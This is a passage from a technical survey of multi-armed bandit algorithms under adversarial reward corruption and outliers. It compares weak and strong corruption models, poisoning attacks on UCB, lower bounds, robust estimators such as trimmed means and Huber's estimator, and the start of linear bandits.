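Lykouris and colleagues exclude this kind of offsetting in Theorem 5 by counting runs with negative regret as zero. The expected positive part of the regret is then at least of order T^(ε−δ) for every δ > 0, on a problem whose budget is between T^ε and T^ε′. Since ε′ can be close to ε, this is nearly linear in C. The result holds even if the algorithm's regret on clean data grows as (log T)^α, provided α < 2. It therefore applies to Tsallis-INF, whose square-root bound holds only on average.

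The theorems say little about how common the bad runs are. The "constant probability" in the proof of Theorem 4 is at least

½ · ( (½ − Δ)/(½ + Δ) )^(2m),

where m is of order 1/Δ². With Δ = 0.1 and m = 100, this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. It does not shrink as T grows, which is all the theorem needs, but for practical horizons it guarantees almost nothing.

### Is the square root optimal?

Ito proved a lower bound for pseudo-regret itself. For any bandit algorithm and at least four arms, some problem that satisfies the self-bounding constraint forces observed-reward regret of order

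K/Δ + √(CK/Δ),

or √(KT) if that is smaller. When the gaps are all equal, this matches the bound for Tsallis-INF up to a factor of log T. Ito conjectures that the lower bound is the one with room for improvement, at least for algorithms that do well on every clean problem. When the learner sees the rewards of all the options in every round, he closes the gap completely. There the optimal order is log K/Δ + √(C log K/Δ).

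The adversary in Ito's proof keeps the best arm ahead but reduces the gap from Δ to √(ΔK/C) for the first C/Δ rounds, which is just small enough to keep the learner from finding the best arm in that time. With four arms, a gap of 0.2 and C = 10,000, the gap becomes about 0.009 for 50,000 rounds. A learner that plays all four arms equally has a regret of only about 335 on the observed rewards in those rounds, because the altered rewards are almost the same for every arm.

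Its clean regret over the same rounds is 7,500, since each of the 37,500 plays of a worse arm loses 0.2. Clean regret is at most 2C larger than observed-reward regret, so the bound for Tsallis-INF becomes 2C + 2√(2SC) when C is large. The second term is at most S + 2C, so the bound is of order S + C. Moving to clean regret thus brings back the term linear in C, which is unavoidable because no algorithm can have clean regret below order C.

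The square root therefore helps when corruption changes the actual outcome. When corruption changes only the feedback, as in click fraud, Tsallis-INF's regret bound is still better than BARBAT's by about one logarithmic factor, at least when a single arm is best. But Tsallis-INF's bound on clean regret holds only on average, while BARBAR's holds with high probability.

### Simulations and computing cost

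Zimmert and Seldin compared both versions of Tsallis-INF with UCB1 (a standard form of UCB), Thompson sampling, Exp3 and two earlier algorithms designed for both kinds of rewards, Exp3++ and Broad. They ran each test 100 times for up to 10 million rounds, varying the number of arms and the gaps. On clean data, with a mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1 − Δ)/2 for all others, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, the low-noise version of Tsallis-INF was a close second, and the basic version was third. UCB1, Exp3 and Exp3++ did worse, and Broad's regret was too high for practical use.

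In the second test, the gap stayed the same but the losses of all arms rose and fell together. The best arm's mean loss alternated between 0 and 1 − Δ, while that of every other arm alternated between Δ and 1. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the other algorithms were nearly unaffected. A plain average depends on when the learner played an arm, so a worse arm played mostly in low-loss phases can look better than the best arm. Importance weighting avoids this bias by estimating every arm's loss over all rounds.

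Neither test involves an adversary with a limited budget. The second shows robustness to drift, for which the constant in the self-bounding constraint is 0. Liu and colleagues did simulate such an adversary, and the mirror-descent method related to Tsallis-INF had about the same regret as BARBAR.

Tsallis-INF takes more computation per round than elimination, but not much more. Elimination updates one average, compares it with the others and has nothing left to compute once a single arm remains. Tsallis-INF has to find a new x in every round. Zimmert and Seldin use Newton's method, starting from the previous round's x and repeating two steps:

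p(a) ← t / (L̂(a) − x)² for every arm, then x ← x − √t · (Σ p(a) − 1) / (2 Σ p(a)^1.5).

They report that very few repetitions are enough. Each one takes a few operations per arm, so with nine arms and ten repetitions, 100,000 rounds would need roughly 50 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second. The much longer running time that Liu and colleagues measured for mirror descent is therefore probably due to a slower general-purpose solver. Tsallis-INF also needs little memory because it stores one running total per arm, whereas the multi-layer race keeps separate records for every layer.

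## An adversary who sees the chosen arm

Every method for an unknown budget, from the multi-layer race to Tsallis-INF, has relied on weak corruption, where the adversary commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm. Strong corruption drops this assumption, which is not always realistic. A click-fraud bot, for example, sees which advertisement the website is showing before it decides whether to click.

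### What the adversary sees and pays for

In each round, the learner plays an arm a(t), and the arm yields a reward. The adversary sees both, replaces the reward with any number between 0 and 1, and shows the learner only the result. Its budget counts only changes to the chosen arm:

C ≥ Σₜ | r̃(t,a(t)) − r(t,a(t)) |.

This sum is never larger than the weak one, which adds up the largest change over all arms in each round (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*). A regret bound for strong corruption therefore also holds for weak corruption with the same C, but not the other way round.

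Suppose the adversary wants arm A, with mean reward 0.7, to show a reward of 0 whenever the learner plays it. Under weak corruption, the adversary has to change A's reward in every round where the learner might play A, which takes a total corruption of about 700,000 over a million rounds. Under strong corruption, it needs to change the reward only when the learner does play A, so if the learner plays A 1,000 times, the total is about 700. All regret in this section is clean regret.

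### Why random choice stops helping

Dilution protects a slow layer of the multi-layer race because the adversary can't tell in advance when the learner will use that layer. An adversary that sees the chosen arm doesn't need to know the layer, because it can set A's reward to 0 whenever the learner plays A. With a billion rounds and δ = 0.01, each layer then discards A after playing it about 720 times, which takes about 500 units of corruption. Nineteen layers discard A before the rounds run out, and the rest play it only about 950 times in total. So about 10,200 units of corruption make the learner play B in nearly all of the billion rounds, for a regret of almost 200 million. With the same amount of weak corruption, layer 14 would receive less than one unit on average and would keep A.

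BARBAR fails in a similar way. A strong adversary can apply all its corruption in an epoch, C_m, to the n(a) plays of one arm a. This shifts the arm's average by C_m/n(a) instead of about C_m/N, where N is the length of the epoch. Once A looks bad, BARBAR plays it about 45,000 times per epoch, however long the epoch is. Setting all those rewards to 0 takes about 31,000 units of corruption per epoch. Over a billion rounds, the corruption totals about 263,000, and the regret is again almost 200 million, compared with 396,000 on clean data.

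A strong adversary can exploit Tsallis-INF's weighted estimates by waiting to corrupt feedback until the learner draws a rare arm. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* describes this attack for estimates of this kind. At round one million on clean data, a single loss of 1 from B adds about 40,000 to B's estimated total loss. The strong adversary can cancel this with one unit of corruption, whereas a weak adversary would need about 40,000 units on average for the same effect.

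### Attacks on standard algorithms

Much of the early work on this model studied how to attack the learner. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), the attacker picks a target arm and lowers the reward of any other arm that the learner plays, so that the target always looks best. The learner soon stops playing the other arms, which leaves the attacker few rewards to change. Against UCB and ε-greedy, which plays the best-looking arm except for occasional random exploration, the total change to the rewards grows only with log T. In one simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB played the target arm in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without the attack.

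*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) extended these attacks to other algorithms. It also covers an offline attacker, who alters stored rewards before the algorithm's next update.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total corruption needed to attack UCB and Thompson sampling to order √(log T), up to smaller factors, and proved that it can't go lower. The corruption needed against ε-greedy stays at order log T, because that algorithm explores on a fixed schedule. In simulations over a million rounds, with a gap of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the total corruption against UCB fell from about 242 to 16.

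The reduction in total corruption depends on very large changes to the rewards. Each time the learner plays another arm, the attacker pushes that arm's average down by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of plays, so about ½ log log T plays are enough. This attack is impossible in the model used here because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two averages can then differ by at most 1, and UCB keeps returning to an arm until its confidence width is below 1, which takes order log T plays. Total corruption of order log T is still tiny compared with T.

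### A lower bound of order KC

These attacks succeed against algorithms that do not account for corruption. Wang and colleagues also state that with K arms and more than KC rounds, a strong adversary can force any algorithm to incur regret of order KC, even if the learner knows C. They credit this result to Bogunovic and colleagues, who proved it for linear bandits.

Suppose one arm, chosen at random, always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary changes the 1 to a 0, until its budget runs out. Up to that point the learner sees only zeros, so its choices can't depend on which arm is good.

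In the first KC/2 rounds, fewer than half of the arms can be played more than C times each, because playing half of them that often would take more than KC/2 rounds. So with probability at least one half, the good arm has been played at most C times and the adversary has not run out of budget. In that case, the learner has played worthless arms in at least KC/2 − C rounds, losing 1 each time.

With ten arms and C = 1,000, this covers 5,000 rounds. At least six arms have 1,000 plays or fewer, so with probability at least 60% the regret is 4,000 or more. (For two arms the count gives zero, but the lower bound of order C from weak corruption still applies.)

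A weak adversary could also hide the good arm for those 5,000 rounds, but it would have to change the arm's reward in every round, using 5,000 units of corruption instead of 1,000. The strong adversary needs to change the reward only when the learner pulls that arm. Since BARBAT and Tsallis-INF keep the regret due to corruption to order C in the weak model, the factor K is a real difference between the two models.

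When the learner knows the corruption budget C, elimination with widened intervals matches the lower bound. Regret changes little even when the rewards follow no distribution. For that case, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* credits Yang and colleagues (2020) with regret of order √(KT log K) + KC log T, again with C known.

### Low regret on clean data makes an attack cheap

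The problem is much harder when the budget is unknown. Bogunovic and colleagues show that, with two arms, a learner with regret R on clean data can't withstand a budget of 2R. They prove this by comparing two problems that look the same to the learner.

In the clean problem, A has mean 0.3, B has mean 0.5, and the rewards are not corrupted. If the learner's expected regret is R, it plays A an average of 5R times, because each play of A adds 0.2 to the regret. In the corrupted problem, A has mean 0.7, but the adversary changes four out of every seven 1s from A to 0s, so A still appears to have mean 0.3. The expected corruption is 0.4 per play of A, or 2R in total. The learner still plays A about 5R times, but A is now the better arm, so the learner loses 0.2 in nearly every round.

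The adversary needs a smaller corruption budget when there are more arms. He et al. consider a clean problem in which the best arm has mean 1/4 and the other K − 1 arms have mean 1/8. A learner with regret at most R on this problem plays the worse arms at most 8R times in total on average, so it plays at least one of them at most 8R/(K − 1) times on average. In the corrupted problem, that arm's true mean is 3/8, but the adversary changes its observed rewards so that the mean still appears to be 1/8. A budget of about 4R/K is then enough to cause linear regret in at least half of all runs.

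Wang and colleagues quote the theorem with a budget of order R, which is more than the adversary needs when K is large. If the learner has the usual √(KT) regret on clean data, a budget of order √(T/K) is enough to defeat it. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is 316 rather than 3,162, ignoring constants.

This does not contradict the bounds for a known budget, where R is already of order KC. The difficulty arises when an algorithm must have low regret at C = 0 and also protect against every larger C.

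Against an adversary who sees the chosen arm, no algorithm can guarantee regret of at most (log T)^k + C^α for any fixed k and α. Such an algorithm would have regret of at most (log T)^k at C = 0, so a corruption budget of that order could cause regret proportional to T. But at that budget, the guarantee would limit regret to a power of log T, which is a contradiction. BARBAR achieves a bound of this form under weak corruption, with α = 1.

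By the same calculation, a regret bound of the form T^a + C^b requires b ≥ 1/a, so a learner with √T regret on clean data must have a corruption term of at least C². A bound of the form T^a·C^b requires b ≥ 1/a − 1.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the argument to linear models with Gaussian noise and concludes that a learner can't in general achieve the known-budget rate when C is unknown.

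### Phase elimination with shrinking budgets

Wang and colleagues give two kinds of algorithm for an unknown strong budget. PE-WR (phase elimination with wide confidence radius) doubles the length of each phase and starts its averages afresh every time. In phase h, it plays each remaining arm n ≥ 2^h times and then discards arms using the width

√( log(2KH/δ) / n ) + Ĉ/n, with Ĉ = min( √(T/K), 2^(H−h−1) ),

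where H is about log₂ T. Discarded arms never return. With two arms and a million rounds, the assumed budget Ĉ stays at 707 through phase 8 and then falls to 512, 256, 128 and so on.

It may seem odd to prepare for less corruption as time goes on. The reason is that later phases are longer, so a given amount of corruption moves the averages less. Suppose the adversary spends its whole budget C in one phase to get the best arm discarded in favor of an arm with gap Δ. Its changes have to make up for the true difference, Δn, and then exceed twice the learner's allowance, so

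C > Δn + 2Ĉ.

Once Ĉ has started to halve, n·Ĉ is at least T/4. Since Ĉ is below C/2, n is above T/(2C), so the gap Δ is below C/n < 2C²/T. The learner may lose the best arm, but what remains is almost as good, and the loss over all T rounds is at most 2C².

In the early phases, the cap of √(T/K) protects the best arm until C exceeds twice that amount. By then KC² is larger than T, and a bound of that order is trivial. The full guarantee is regret of order

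√(KT) + KC²,

up to logarithms, with high probability. Wang and colleagues call the C² term tight. That is right as a statement about exponents, but the lower bound applies at budgets near √T and does not show that smaller ones must cost C².

### Selecting among guessed budgets

The other approach, MS-SE-WR, runs about log₂ T copies of elimination with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A selector treats the copies as arms. In each round it draws a copy at random, the copy chooses the arm, and the selector scores the copy by the reward. The right copy is the one with the smallest assumed budget that is at least C. Unlike the layers in the multi-layer race, each copy makes its own allowance for corruption.

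If the selector knew the right copy, the regret would be of order √(KTC), using a version of elimination that stops discarding arms at a preset point. The price of searching depends on the selector. With EXP3.P, a variant of Exp3, suppose every copy keeps at least a share p of the rounds. The right copy then learns from only pT rounds, which raises its regret over the whole run to order √(KTC/p), while the wrong copies cost about pT. Setting p = T^(−1/3) gives a total of order

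√(KC) · T^(2/3).

CORRAL, a selector for combining bandit algorithms, keeps the √T but replaces the factor √(KC) with KC, which gives KC·√T. Both results are for pseudo-regret and ignore logarithmic factors.

The selector chooses at random, which strong corruption can exploit. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* notes that COBE, another selection method, requires the adversary to fix its corruption before the draw. With EXP3.P, the damage seems tolerable. A changed reward enters the selector's estimates with a weight of at most 1/p, so a budget of C can distort them by at most C·T^(1/3) in total. This is below √C·T^(2/3) until C reaches T^(2/3), where the regret bound is already linear in T.

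### Comparing the guarantees

To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues set C = T^β, keep K fixed and look at the power of T in each bound. Of the two selectors, CORRAL has the better bound when β < 1/3 and EXP3.P when β > 1/3. Phase elimination has a better bound than both up to β = 4/9, after which EXP3.P is ahead, so CORRAL's bound is never the best of the three.

The comparison leaves out the simplest option, which is to run elimination with one fixed guess for C. The table includes two such guesses.

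| β | Guess √(T/K) | Guess T^(2/3)/K | Phase elimination | CORRAL | EXP3.P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4/9 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The guess √(T/K) does at least as well as phase elimination and CORRAL in every row, and the guess T^(2/3)/K does at least as well as EXP3.P. A fixed guess of R/K gives regret of order R for every budget up to R/K, provided R is at least √(KT). He and colleagues' theorem shows that no learner with clean-data regret R can tolerate a budget much larger than R/K. They make the same point about their own fixed-guess algorithm for linear problems. So in the worst case over all gaps, adaptive methods can improve on a fixed guess only by logarithmic and constant factors.

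Algorithms such as phase elimination can still do better than a fixed guess on particular problems. With arms A and B and a million rounds of clean data, phase elimination discards B at the end of phase 12 and has a regret of about 1,640, compared with 2,390 for the fixed guess of 707. But phase elimination is easier to attack. An adversary that lowers A's rewards and raises B's can get A discarded in phase 10 with about 910 units of corruption, whereas the fixed guess withstands up to about 2,150 units.

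In Wang and colleagues' simulations with ten arms and 200,000 rounds, phase elimination also had lower regret than the fixed guess when there was no corruption. The multi-layer race did well without corruption, did poorly at C = 6,000 and failed at C = 9,000. At 9,000, only the model-selection algorithms kept their regret sublinear. Wang and colleagues take this as agreement with their theory, but √(KC)·T^(2/3) is then about a million, five times the number of rounds, so the bound can't explain the result. The attack came from the 2018 work on UCB, and an attack aimed at the model-selection algorithms might do more harm.

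### Settling for a share of the best reward

For every learner with sublinear regret on clean data, some sublinear budget lets the adversary defeat it, so Zuo proposes a weaker goal. Whenever C is sublinear in T, the learner should collect at least a 1 − ε share of the best arm's total reward, minus a term that is also sublinear in T.

A simple rule achieves this. In each round, the learner plays each arm other than the current leader with probability ε/K, and otherwise plays the leader. It never stops exploring, so a good arm that the adversary has made look bad keeps producing new rewards, and the adversary must keep falsifying them to hide the arm. Zuo proves the same guarantee for a rule that plays each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with its average reward relative to the leader's. In simulations of both rules, a learner that explored more found the best arm sooner after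 an attack but lost more reward in the long run.

With ε = 0.1, the learner in the running example plays whichever arm looks worse in 5% of rounds. If the adversary has 10,000 units of corruption and sets A's reward to 0 until they run out, A's average overtakes B's again after 50,000 plays of A. At that rate, this takes about a million rounds and adds 190,000 to the regret. Over a billion rounds, the learner's total regret is about 10.2 million, or 1.5% of the reward from always playing A, and nearly all of it comes from exploration.

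## A constant fraction of outliers

A fixed budget C makes up a smaller share of the data as the rounds go by, but the share of bad data from many sources doesn't shrink. For example, doubling the number of survey respondents also doubles the number of useless answers from people who didn't read the question. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) cites estimates that between 1% and 30% of survey responses are careless, most often 8% to 12%.

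The statistician Peter Huber introduced a model for data with a constant fraction of outliers in 1964. Each observation is an outlier with a fixed probability η (most papers write ε) and otherwise a draw from the arm's distribution, so total corruption grows in proportion to T. All regret in this section is clean regret.

### A bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose that rewards and outliers both lie between 0 and 1. If an arm has mean μ and its outliers have mean z, the learner sees rewards with mean

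(1 − η)μ + ηz.

This differs from μ by at most η. The arm's average settles at the contaminated mean, however many times the learner plays it. An interval that is to contain the true mean therefore needs the width

w(n) = √(L/n) + η, with L = ln(2KT/δ),

where the constant η takes the place of C/n.

The adversary does the most harm by setting the best arm's outliers to 0 and the other arm's to 1. The observed gap is then (1 − η)Δ − η, which is positive when η is below Δ/(1 + Δ). For arms A and B, with means 0.7 and 0.5, this threshold is 1/6. The table shows one case below the threshold and one above it, with a million rounds and δ = 0.01.

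| | η = 0.05 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mean of A | 0.665 | 0.525 |
| Observed mean of B | 0.525 | 0.625 |
| Regret, plain elimination | 809 | 198,400 |
| Regret, intervals widened by η | 9,905 | 100,000 |

At η = 0.05, A still looks better, and plain elimination, which does not take η as an input, discards B after about 4,043 plays of each arm. The total corruption in this run is about 35,000, more than 150 times the 222 units that made the same algorithm discard A in the budget model. This corruption does so little damage because the adversary cannot use it all at the start. Widening the intervals only delays the decision here.

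At η = 0.25, B looks better than A. Plain elimination therefore discards A, while elimination with widened intervals never discards either arm and keeps alternating between them. No learner can guarantee regret below 100,000, because the adversary can make the two arms indistinguishable. If the outliers instead have mean 0.3 on A and 0.9 on B, both arms return a reward of 1 in 60% of rounds. If A and B exchanged their true means, the adversary could exchange the outliers as well, and the learner would see the same data. In one of these two problems, the learner must play the worse arm at least half the time on average.

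An adversary can hide any gap up to η/(1 − η) in this way, so worst-case regret is at least ηT/2. Plain elimination matches this bound up to a constant factor, plus its usual regret, because with high probability the arm it ends up with is at most η/(1 − η) worse than the best.

The adversary is stronger if it can choose which observations to replace. Niss and Tewari give an example with means p and p − η, where the adversary turns enough of the second arm's zeros into ones to make the arms look the same. They conclude that sublinear regret is impossible once η exceeds the gap. But half the gap is enough, because the adversary can corrupt both arms. If A has mean 0.7 and B has mean 0.5, and the adversary turns 10% of A's rewards from 1 to 0 and 10% of B's from 0 to 1, both averages converge to 0.6.

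### Why the median survives unbounded outliers

The sample mean is useless if outliers can have any size. With η = 0.01, a thousand plays of an arm include about ten outliers, and if each is −1,000, they lower the average by about 10. An adversary can shift the average further by choosing larger outliers, so no finite interval around it is guaranteed to contain the true mean. Observed-reward regret may also be undefined, because, as Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) point out in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, the observed rewards may not have a finite mean.

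The median depends only on how many observations lie on each side of it, so an outlier of a million affects it no more than any other value above it. If a fraction η of the data are huge outliers, the median of all the data is the 1/(2(1 − η)) quantile of the genuine rewards. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, prove that no outlier distribution can move the median further from the 50% quantile in either direction. At η = 0.1, the median moves to the 55.6% quantile, a shift of at most 0.14 standard deviations for normally distributed rewards.

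This gives a finite interval. Let f be the lowest density of the arm's genuine rewards near their median. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

| sample median − true median | ≤ (1/f) · ( η/(2(1 − η)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) ).

The first term is the bias, which remains however much data is collected. The second is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. The density matters because moving the median past a few genuine rewards shifts it further where those rewards are sparse. If the adversary can choose which observations to replace, η/(2(1 − η)) becomes η, which nearly doubles the bias.

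### Finding the best arm

Altschuler and colleagues use this interval for best-arm identification. The learner tries to identify the arm with the highest true median in as few plays as possible, and the rewards it collects along the way don't count. In their example, a researcher surveys academics to find the best-paid department, but some respondents give yearly instead of monthly salaries or convert currencies wrongly. If salaries can range from zero to a million dollars, outliers in 10% of the responses can move the mean by around $100,000.

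Suppose the salaries in each of two departments are spread evenly over a $100,000 range. The density is then 1/100,000, and if 10% of the responses are outliers, they can move each median by at most $5,556. If the true medians are $20,000 apart, the adversary can shrink the gap to about $8,900, which multiplies the number of responses needed by about five. If they are only $10,000 apart, no number of responses is enough.

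In general, let U(a) be the bias limit for arm a and a* the best arm. What matters is the effective gap,

Δ̃(a) = Δ(a) − U(a) − U(a*),

where Δ(a) is here the difference between medians. A version of elimination that uses sample medians finds the best arm after a number of plays of order Σ log(K/(δΔ̃(a)))/Δ̃(a)², apart from a start-up phase in which the interval is not yet valid. Altschuler and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Σ log(1/δ)/Δ̃(a)², so only a logarithmic factor is missing. The learner needs an upper limit on η and a lower limit on the density. The paper has no simulations.

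Some faster algorithms for clean data do not adapt to outliers. They may discard the best arm for one that is nearly as good, which works only if these small losses add up to a small total. With outliers, each comparison adds a new bias, so the total can be much larger.

### From medians to regret

In *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019) proposed the simplest way to keep regret low, which is to replace each arm's average in UCB with its median. Niss and Tewari say the guarantee covers normally distributed rewards and bounded outliers, although the learner doesn't need to know the bound. Basu and colleagues add that η must be below Δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

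The restriction to normal rewards matters because regret depends on means, and a median is a good estimate of the mean only if the distribution is roughly symmetric. For example, two advertisements with click rates of 70% and 60% both have a median reward of 1.

Niss and Tewari use a trimmed mean instead. The learner sorts an arm's n rewards, drops the lowest and highest αn of them, and averages the rest. As long as α is at least η, any outlier that survives the trimming lies between two genuine rewards, so it can't be arbitrarily large. For genuine rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the interval in round t is

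| trimmed mean − μ | ≤ σ/(1 − 2α) · ( √(4 ln t / n) + 4α√(6 ln t) ),

with probability at least 1 − 4/t². The second term is again the bias. It contains a logarithm because the proof allows every surviving outlier to be as large as the largest genuine reward.

This makes the interval very wide. At α = 0.05 and a million rounds, the bias term is about 2σ, but an adversary who replaces the lowest 5% of normally distributed rewards with huge numbers moves the trimmed mean by only about 0.2σ.

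Their algorithm, crUCB, plays the arm with the highest trimmed mean plus σ/(1 − 2α) · √(4 ln t / n). It leaves out the bias term, which is the same for every arm and so would not change the ranking. The adversary may see all past and future rewards and choose which ones to replace, as long as at most a fraction η of each arm's rewards are corrupted at any time. If

η ≤ α ≤ Δ / ( 4(Δ + 4σ√(6 ln T)) ),

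where Δ is the smallest gap, regret is of order Σ σ² log T/Δ(a), or √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are. For larger α, up to ¼, the bound gains a term of order ασT/(1 − 4α), ignoring logarithms.

Niss and Tewari tested crUCB on five arms over 1,000 rounds, with ratings from 0 to 10 and a gap of 1. At contamination rates of 5% and 10%, Tsallis-INF got noticeably worse while crUCB was only slightly affected, and the median method of Kapoor and colleagues could do about as well. The theorem covers less than 1% contamination in this problem, so crUCB worked at higher rates than it is guaranteed to. The adversary was mild, though, because it corrupted rewards at random times, and the results are averages of only ten runs.

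Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Robust Matroid Bandit Optimization*, extend the method to choosing several arms at once, such as the links of a network that connect all its nodes. Their algorithm works with a median, a trimmed mean or a shorth mean, which averages the data in the shortest interval containing a fraction 1 − α of them. They describe a sharp change from sublinear to linear regret when η reaches the smallest gap. But their theorem for small η needs η to be far smaller than that, under nearly the same condition as the theorem for crUCB, and their adversary can hide a gap of 2η by corrupting both arms. Their interval for the median also can't hold for all the distributions they allow. With η = 0 it shrinks to zero width around the mean, but an arm that gives a reward of 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 otherwise has mean 0.7 and median 1.

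### Heavy tails as well as outliers

Basu and colleagues drop the assumption of light tails and require only that genuine rewards have finite variance. Their example is a beekeeper who compares treatments by counting dead mites. With an average count of 100, a simple random model predicts a standard deviation of 10, but in published data it was over 200. Some of that spread may be real variation and some may come from counting errors, and the beekeeper can't tell which. The outliers come from "Nature", which doesn't react to the learner.

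They use Huber's estimator, the value θ at which

Σ ψ(Xᵢ − θ) = 0,

where ψ cuts every deviation off at ±β. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a very small one gives the median. Methods for heavy tails without outliers let β grow like σ√n. With outliers this fails, because a fraction η of the data each pull with strength β, for a bias of order ησ√n. Basu and colleagues therefore keep β fixed.

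Their algorithm, HuberUCB, adds a confidence term to this estimate. For symmetric rewards, β = 4σ and η below 10%, its regret is logarithmic if the reduced gap

Δ̃ = Δ(p − η) − 32ση

is positive, where p is the share of genuine rewards within 2σ of their mean, which is at least ¾. Their lower bound, from a family of yes-or-no rewards, contains a much larger reduced gap, Δ(1 − η) − 2ση. At η = 0.05, the lower bound rules out success only for gaps below about 0.11σ, whereas with p = ¾ the guarantee starts at 2.3σ. The learner has to know σ and η. Basu and colleagues consider η hard to estimate, since outliers need not look unusual.

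In simulations with three arms and 100 runs, Basu and colleagues report logarithmic regret for HuberUCB after an initial period of exploration, and linear regret for Exp3 and two heavy-tail methods whenever there were outliers. HuberUCB's logarithmic regret is hard to explain in the test with rewards of 0 or 1. The two best arms had means of 0.99 and 0.97, but with 5% of outliers they gave a reward of 1 in about 94% and 97% of rounds, respectively. Nothing in the observed rewards favored the better arm, so the result probably depends on how they set the parameters. They used β = 0.1σ in that test, far below the 4σ in the theorem.

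*CRIMED* (2023), short for Corruption Robust IMED, continues this line of work on unbounded outliers. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that recent research on such models has produced gap-dependent lower bounds and algorithms that match them as T grows.

Trimmed means have also spread to reinforcement learning. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) bounds the error of a trimmed mean of M samples by a constant times

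σ( √η + √(ln(8/δ)/M) ),

assuming only finite variance. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a similar estimator, which takes its cutoffs from half the samples and then averages the other half, with values beyond the cutoffs pulled in to them.

The bias is of order √η instead of η because rare large rewards may be genuine. Consider an arm whose reward is σ/√η with probability η and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about σ and its mean is σ√η. An arm whose reward is always 0 could produce the same data once outliers are included, so no estimator can tell the two apart. At η = 0.01, the resulting uncertainty in the mean is of order 0.1σ, whereas for normal rewards the median's bias is at most 0.013σ.

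### Moving between a rate and a budget

If rewards and outliers lie between 0 and 1, the budget model's regret bounds for weak corruption also apply here, with C about ηT. Whether outliers hit the arms in the same rounds doesn't matter, since the learner sees only one arm per round. Hu and Chen's bound for BARBAT then becomes ηT plus terms that grow only logarithmically with T, which has the right order in the worst case. BARBAR's bound becomes KηT, which is trivial once η reaches 1/K.

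Substituting ηT for C wastes information when η is well below the gap. For A and B at η = 0.05, the budget would be 50,000. With intervals widened by C/n, the learner would then never discard B, and its regret would be 100,000, compared with 809 for plain elimination. It is better to treat the contaminated rewards as a separate bandit problem with a gap of at least (1 − η)Δ − η. Tsallis-INF's guarantee for drifting rewards applies to this problem even if the outliers change from round to round, so the algorithm's regret is logarithmic whenever that gap is positive.

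Guarantees for a fixed rate do not carry over to a fixed budget, because a budget lets the adversary corrupt every early reward. Niss and Tewari simulated such an attack, and all the algorithms they tested did poorly, although Tsallis-INF recovered somewhat. They left out BARBAR, which can handle early attacks in theory, because its first epoch would have taken up all 1,000 rounds.

A learner that knows C can wait until it has played each arm C/η times before relying on the averages, since corruption can then have shifted each average by at most η. If η is a fixed fraction of the gap, this adds about as much regret as widening the confidence intervals.

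Strong corruption forces a factor K on regret in the budget model, but the linear term in Niss and Tewari's bound has no such factor. Although their adversary also sees the chosen arm, each arm has its own corruption limit, so the adversary cannot direct all its corruption at the best arm.

Unbounded outliers are outside the budget model, where a single reward of 1,000 would use up about 1,000 units of C. If the learner knows the range of genuine rewards, it can clip every observation to that range. Each outlier then adds at most the width of the range to C, and the budget bounds apply again.

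## Linear bandits: widened confidence ellipsoids and weighted regression

The methods so far learn about each arm separately, so they have to try every arm, which is impractical for a website with 100,000 advertisements. In a linear bandit, d features describe each arm, such as an advertisement's topic, price and format, and the mean reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Playing one arm therefore gives information about similar arms, and regret depends mainly on d instead of K. In the contextual version, the available arms change from round to round, for example because the features also describe the current visitor.

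Sharing information also helps an adversary, because one false reward changes the estimates for many arms. Unless stated otherwise, corruption in this section is strong, C counts only changes to the chosen arm's reward, and regret is clean regret.

### Ridge regression and the confidence ellipsoid

Let θ be the vector of d unknown coefficients. An arm with feature vector x, of length at most 1, has mean reward equal to the inner product ⟨x,θ⟩. K unrelated arms are the special case in which d = K and each arm has its own coordinate.

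Ridge regression estimates θ by least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients. If the learner played xᵢ in round i and saw reward rᵢ, then

V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ rᵢxᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 sets the penalty. The matrix V measures how much data the learner has in each direction. The uncertainty about an arm x is

u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

For an arm with its own coordinate, this is 1/√(λ + n) after n plays.

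On clean data, θ lies with high probability in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in the directions where the learner has much data. The estimated reward of an arm x is then within a confidence width βu(x) of its mean, where the ellipsoid's radius β is of order √(d log T). OFUL (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2011) plays the arm with the highest ⟨x,θ̂⟩ + βu(x). As with other UCB methods, the regret in a round is at most twice the confidence width of the arm played.

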